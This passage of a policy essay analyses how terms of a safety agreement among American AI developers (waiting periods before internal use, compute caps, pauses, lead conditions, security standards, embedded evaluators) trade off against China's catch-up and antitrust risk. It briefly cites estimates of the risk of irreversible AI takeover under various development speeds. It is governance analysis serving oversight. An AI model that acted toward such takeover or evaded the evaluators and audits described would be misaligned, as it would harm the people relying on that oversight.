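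The estimate weakens the objection that Anthropic is giving its lead to China, because three days is less than 2 percent of a seven-month lead. It also weakens the case for the delay as a way to postpone danger, since governments and safety researchers can do little with three extra days.

But if Anthropic uses the delay to improve its security, that could save far more than three days of the lead.

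Waiting periods before companies use a new model in AI research, such as Anthropic's 14-day period, would have a larger effect. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. The table combines the AI Futures Project's median estimates with the assumption that half of China's progress comes from copying.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | 1 to 2 days |
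| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 1 week |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | About 1 month |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | About 2 months |

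The figures for waiting periods are very uncertain, and they assume that the leading developer keeps to the waiting periods until it reaches the milestone. A month could also matter much more by then, because AI that does most of its own research might make a year's normal progress in a month.

Lifland would use the lead differently. He wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the Americans would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. If the lead were six months and half of China's progress came from copying, the negotiators would have between eight months and a year before Chinese developers caught up. The Americans would need to resume well before then to keep any of the lead.

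## Which terms of an agreement give outsiders an advantage?

Outsiders gain most from terms that slow the signatories' research, because they can use the time to catch up. They gain less from release delays, which mainly cost the signatories sales, and almost nothing from shared safety information. A common security standard could leave them worse off. The foreign free-rider objection can therefore be right about only some terms of an agreement.

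Four questions help to sort the terms:

1. What does the term cost a signatory?
2. Do customers notice?
3. Does it slow the signatory's research?
4. Can an outsider use the opening?

The last question matters because a cost to a signatory doesn't always benefit outsiders. If OpenAI spent an extra $50 million on security, DeepSeek wouldn't receive that money.

The table gives rough judgements, assuming that all the leading American developers sign, no Chinese developer does, and controls on chip exports hold. The last column gives the risk under current antitrust law.

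| Term | Cost to a signatory | Do customers notice? | Does it slow research? | Can outsiders use the opening? | Foreign exposure | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | Staff time | No | No | Only if secrets leak | Low | Low |
| Joint testing | Staff time | No | Barely | Only if secrets leak | Low | Low |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff time | No | Barely | Only if secrets leak | Low | Low |
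| Common security standards | Money, less convenient work | Rarely | Slightly | No, theft gets harder | Low, perhaps below zero | Low to moderate |
| Safety thresholds | Safeguards, delay after a failed test | Sometimes | Only if failure stops research | If they have a similar model | Moderate | Moderate |
| Fixed wait before release | Sales | Yes | No | By winning customers | Low if short, moderate if long | High |
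| Limits on internal use | Research speed | No | Yes | By catching up | Moderate, high if long | Moderate to high |
| Caps on training compute | Research speed | Later | Yes | By catching up | Moderate to high | High |
| Open-ended pause | Research, then sales | Later | Completely | By catching up and winning customers | High | Very high |

Incident reports, joint tests and embedded evaluators all let more people see a company's secrets. An evaluator with an employee's access is also a target for foreign spies. In its scaling policy, Anthropic forbids the outside reviewers of its risk reports to disclose secrets such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but leaves them free to criticise the company. An agreement could set the same rule for every evaluator.

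### Why a security standard can reduce free-riding

By making theft and distillation harder, better security can save more of the American lead than it uses up.

Each company already has reason to protect itself, but a common standard also protects it from its competitors' carelessness. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a thief can choose the least secure developer. As an invented example, suppose two developers each have a 10 percent chance of losing their best model to theft in a year, and a third has a 30 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 43 percent. Bringing the third developer up to the others' standard cuts that chance to 27 percent.

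Anthropic recommends that developers whose AI can automate research have security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The company promises ambitious security research of its own, but won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. An agreement could require SL4 of everyone who signs it.

### Why a release delay can cost sales but not capability

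A developer that holds back a finished model can still use it for research. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported in November 2026 could reduce Anthropic's sales of its newest models, but it doesn't stop the company's researchers from using them.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, estimates that from late February to late September 2026 Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the company's capability index. Its best unreleased model improved by 10.5 points between August and November, a rate at which 5 points takes about six weeks.

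A longer release delay would widen this gap. It could still slow research eventually, because sales help pay for chips, but a delay of a month or two would have little effect.

Some proposals would close the gap instead. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would require 90 days of public use before a model could help build its successor. The public could find faults before the model influenced the next one, but Chinese developers would have 90 days to distil the model before its maker could use it for research. Brinton expects America to keep its lead under such a rule, but that is plausible only if companies get much better at preventing distillation.

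### Why customers don't see the cost of limits on internal use

When a company has to wait before using a new model to help build the next one, its research slows down. Customers notice nothing at first, and could even get the model before the company's researchers do.

Anthropic's 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal. A developer would give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then test the model for a fixed period before using it for anything else. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during testing, partly because banning it would encourage developers to set aside fewer versions for testing.

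A simple formula gives a sense of the cost. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, assumes that software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45,

where labour includes work done by AI. If weaker AI assistants reduced a company's effective labour by a fifth, progress would fall to 0.8^0.55, or 88 percent of its normal speed.

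METR attributes 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because the company would also have had good reason to give its more productive researchers more computing power. If that is right, limits on internal use of AI would put signatories at less of a disadvantage than METR's figure implies, and would also slow AI progress less.

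Delaying the use of new models for AI research gives outsiders a much greater advantage if the delay is longer than the American lead. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use only models at least nine months old for this research. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, American researchers would then have weaker AI assistants than Chinese researchers. American laboratories would still have more computing power but would have given up one of their main advantages. A 90-day delay avoids this problem even if the lead is only four months.

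A freeze is even riskier than a 90-day wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a freeze as a fixed capability level above which a company can't use a model for AI research. A 90-day wait delays improvements in American researchers' AI assistants by three months, whereas a freeze keeps those assistants the same while Chinese researchers' assistants improve.

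### What a cap on computing power costs

An agreement could limit the number of operations in each training run. This limit is easy to define, but companies can offset much of its effect by finding more efficient methods. A cap on the share of computing power that goes to capability research also limits the experiments that lead to those methods.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check these disclosures. The companies would then move some computing power from capability research to customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. In an example on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) reduce capability research from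 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power and give 51 percent to customers.

That cut would slow research to 58 percent of normal speed under Tadepalli's formula if labour stayed the same. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips, and if labour fell in proportion, research would slow to 30 percent. Parrack's estimate implied that an American laboratory could slow to just over half speed and still match its Chinese counterpart, so a laboratory under this cap could either keep pace or fall far behind.

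Companies could instead take computing power for safety research from what they use to serve customers. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), new capabilities would still arrive on the same dates. Extra safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent under full-speed development to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cut capability research reduced the risk further by less than about one percentage point.

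Signatories might therefore get much of the safety benefit while outsiders gain some sales but no research time. This depends on how much extra computing power helps safety research, which nobody knows.

### Thresholds and open-ended pauses

A safety threshold affects only models that fail it, and only until the developer fixes the problem. If a failed test delays a model's release but research continues, outsiders can gain little more than sales. They can also gain research time if a failed test stops training at every signatory.

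An open-ended pause has no such limit. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". If the signatories don't specify what lifts the pause, a foreign developer that keeps working can expect to overtake them eventually. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that stopping AI progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. That is too sweeping, because a weaker position could be worth accepting if developers used the pause to fix a fault that might have caused a disaster.

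Even a full pause might not stop all progress. Lifland and colleagues would enforce a pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Under that rule, companies could still generate training data in advance, and their engineers could make existing models cheaper to run.

### Holding back only while ahead

Under a lead condition, signatories hold back only while they remain a stated distance ahead of outsiders. They have to agree on how to measure that distance, and recent estimates of the American lead range from about four to nine months.

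Suppose an agreement's restraints end when the signatories' measured lead over Chinese firms falls to three months. Evaluators measure the lead every three months, with an error of up to two months. If signatories work at half speed and half of Chinese progress comes from copying them, the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month each month. After a measurement just above three months, the restraints would continue, and by the next measurement the true lead could be as little as about 0.25 months (3 − 2 − 0.75).

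A five-month minimum would be safer, but a six-month lead would shrink to that minimum in four months. Signatories have to choose between a high minimum that ends the agreement early and a lower one that may take effect too late.

The companies may also disagree about how to measure the lead. A company that wants to resume work has reason to prefer whichever test shows the smallest lead. The agreement should name the tests in advance, keep the questions private and leave the decision to evaluators.

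The worst flaw of a lead condition is that it can end restraint when danger is highest. If a Chinese developer has nearly caught up with a very capable American model, both sides may be racing with systems they don't know how to control. Signatories could reduce this risk by speeding up in steps and keeping their security rules and safeguards throughout.

### Anthropic's lead condition

The scaling policy that Anthropic adopted in July 2026 contains a lead condition, though it binds only Anthropic. The company promises to delay highly capable models until it can make a strong case for their safety, but the promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

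Anthropic's promise takes effect only when the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and the company can end it simply by changing its mind. The policy doesn't define a significant lead in months, name a test or give the decision to an outsider. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition applies, and will have to use its judgement.

If OpenAI were close behind Anthropic, the condition wouldn't bind Anthropic even if every Chinese developer were years behind. An agreement among American companies could fix this by measuring their lead only over outsiders.

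The condition may also take effect late, because the two tests for a highly capable model are strict. A model that could replace Anthropic's researchers counts only if it costs no more than about five times what they do, and faster AI progress counts only if the rate doubles. In the July revision, Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if the overall rate of progress stays constant or falls, even if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. The company acknowledged that this threshold had been hard to define.

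Anthropic can also rewrite the promise without a competitor's consent. It revised the policy four times between late February and early July 2026. But in April it clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, so the lead condition sets a minimum for its caution, not a maximum.

### Suspending the agreement if an outsider crosses a threshold

A suspension clause releases signatories if an outsider reaches a stated capability, such as the ability to attack power grids. Evaluators can test a Chinese open-weight model on the day it comes out, but a secret model might have crossed the threshold months earlier. A Chinese developer could also cross it by stealing a signatory's model, so a single theft could release every signatory.

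Like a lead condition, this clause can end restraint at the worst time. Lifland and colleagues propose limiting the risk each developer may run and letting the government relax the limit if China accelerated. In their example, each of three companies could run an average risk of irreversible AI takeover of about 1 percent a month. Across the three companies, that adds up to roughly 40 percent over a year and a half. They call this enormously high, even though they think the risk at full speed would be 75 percent. Relaxing the limit would mean accepting still more risk.

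A narrower clause would suspend only the terms that prevent signatories from responding. If a Chinese model could attack power grids, American developers might need their newest models for defence immediately, but they wouldn't need to dismiss their evaluators. annawang's proposal includes such an exception, which lets the auditor approve early use of one named version of a model to deal with a specific incident.

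### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how much time outsiders can gain, but they then know how long they have before the signatories return to full speed. The agreement may also expire before the signatories have fixed the danger.

The return to full speed can itself be dangerous. If a 20 percent cap expired and a company put 66 percent of its computing power back into capability research, the computing power used for that research would more than triple at once. By Tadepalli's formula, research would speed up by about 70 percent even without extra labour. Lifland and colleagues worry most about this after a long international agreement, because unused computing power could accumulate for years. A shorter American agreement could lift its cap gradually over several months.

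### Selling while research slows

Signatories can keep serving customers during a research slowdown, and can serve more of them with the chips the slowdown frees up. This protects their sales as long as their models remain better than Chinese ones. But serving customers also leaves the signatories' models open to distillation.

Companies could use sales to get around the slowdown. They might train on customers' conversations, or pay another company to generate training data with their models. Lifland and colleagues would forbid signatories to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data.

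Someone would still have to check that companies comply. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that to enforce almost any limit on research, auditors need to know how companies use their computing power, because a company that cheated would use chips nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen think strong audits could keep the error in a company's figures to about 6 percent, even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

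### Letting foreign firms join

Signatories could also admit their foreign competitors. Mistral, a French company, would be the easiest to include, since American evaluators could probably get access to it.

A Chinese developer would be harder to include. The Chinese government could keep evaluators out or order the company to leave the agreement, and if only DeepSeek joined, Alibaba and Moonshot could gain the advantage instead. Anthropic says in its policy that developers in a credible safety regime wouldn't need to protect their models from each other, but American officials are unlikely to accept this if one of the developers is subject to Chinese government orders.

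Foreign firms could still join the parts that expose Americans least, such as incident reports and some joint tests. Governments have taken a step in this direction, and Amodei welcomed the White House's plan for an incident-reporting hotline with China.

### When a term is safe from China but not from antitrust law

Incident reports, joint testing, embedded evaluators and security standards are fairly safe on both counts, as long as signatories take the antitrust precautions described earlier.

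A short joint wait before release gives Chinese developers little advantage but carries a high antitrust risk, because it directly delays customers' access to better models. A limit on internal use is more likely to help foreign developers but is easier to defend in court, because customers would struggle to show how it harmed them. An antitrust lawyer and a national security official could therefore rank these two terms in opposite orders.

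The protective clauses raise their own antitrust problems. Signatories need information about unreleased models to measure their lead, but competitors shouldn't exchange that information. They could give it to evaluators who report only whether the lead is above the minimum. Admitting a Chinese developer to the agreement reduces the advantage to foreign firms but leaves customers with fewer alternatives, so a court might judge a joint delay more harshly.

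A lead condition could help signatories if the Attorney General sought an injunction under the July bill. They could point out that their delay would end before Chinese developers caught up.

### A draft agreement with five clauses

Suppose five American developers with a six-month lead draft the agreement in the first column.

| First draft | Exposure | Redraft | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share incident reports within 72 hours, including the model's launch date | Low | Leave out launch dates and let foreign developers join | Low |
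| 2. Meet a common security standard within two years | Low | Meet it within six months, before clauses 4 and 5 begin | Low |
| 3. Wait six months before releasing any new model | Moderate | Test each model for named dangers and release it once it passes | Low to moderate |
| 4. Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | High | Wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research, except in emergencies | Moderate |
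| 5. Stop all training until every signatory agrees to resume | High | Halve computing power for capability research for six months while serving customers | Moderate |

Clause 1 gives outsiders little advantage in either version, but the launch dates create an unnecessary antitrust risk. Clause 2 needs an earlier deadline because a slowdown achieves less if someone can steal the models in the meantime.

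Clause 3 makes signatories wait six months before releasing a model. That is as long as their lead over Chinese developers, who could therefore sell models about as good as the signatories' public ones. The redraft lets signatories release safe models sooner and looks more like an ordinary product standard.

The first version of clause 4 would leave American researchers with weaker AI assistants than Chinese researchers would have. If half of Chinese progress comes from copying, the AI Futures Project's estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days implies that the United States would lose about a month of its lead by the time AI fully automates AI research.

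As first drafted, clause 5 lets any one company keep the others from resuming. If the pause lasted six months, the lead would fall by about three months, on the same assumption about copying. Under the redraft, research would continue at 50 to 73 percent of normal speed, depending on how much AI labour the companies lost along with their chips, and the lead would fall by 0.8 to 1.5 months over the same period.

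Clauses 4 and 5 together would therefore shorten the signatories' lead by at most about two and a half months. The signatories could add a minimum lead of four months. If the lead fell below that, evaluators would relax both clauses in steps, while the first three stayed in force. In the worst case, the lead would reach the minimum in the fifth month.

The developers could probably adopt clauses 1 and 2 under current law, and they would have a reasonable defence of clause 3 as a safety standard. They would want statutory protection before starting clauses 4 and 5, and could seek it during the six months they need for the security work.
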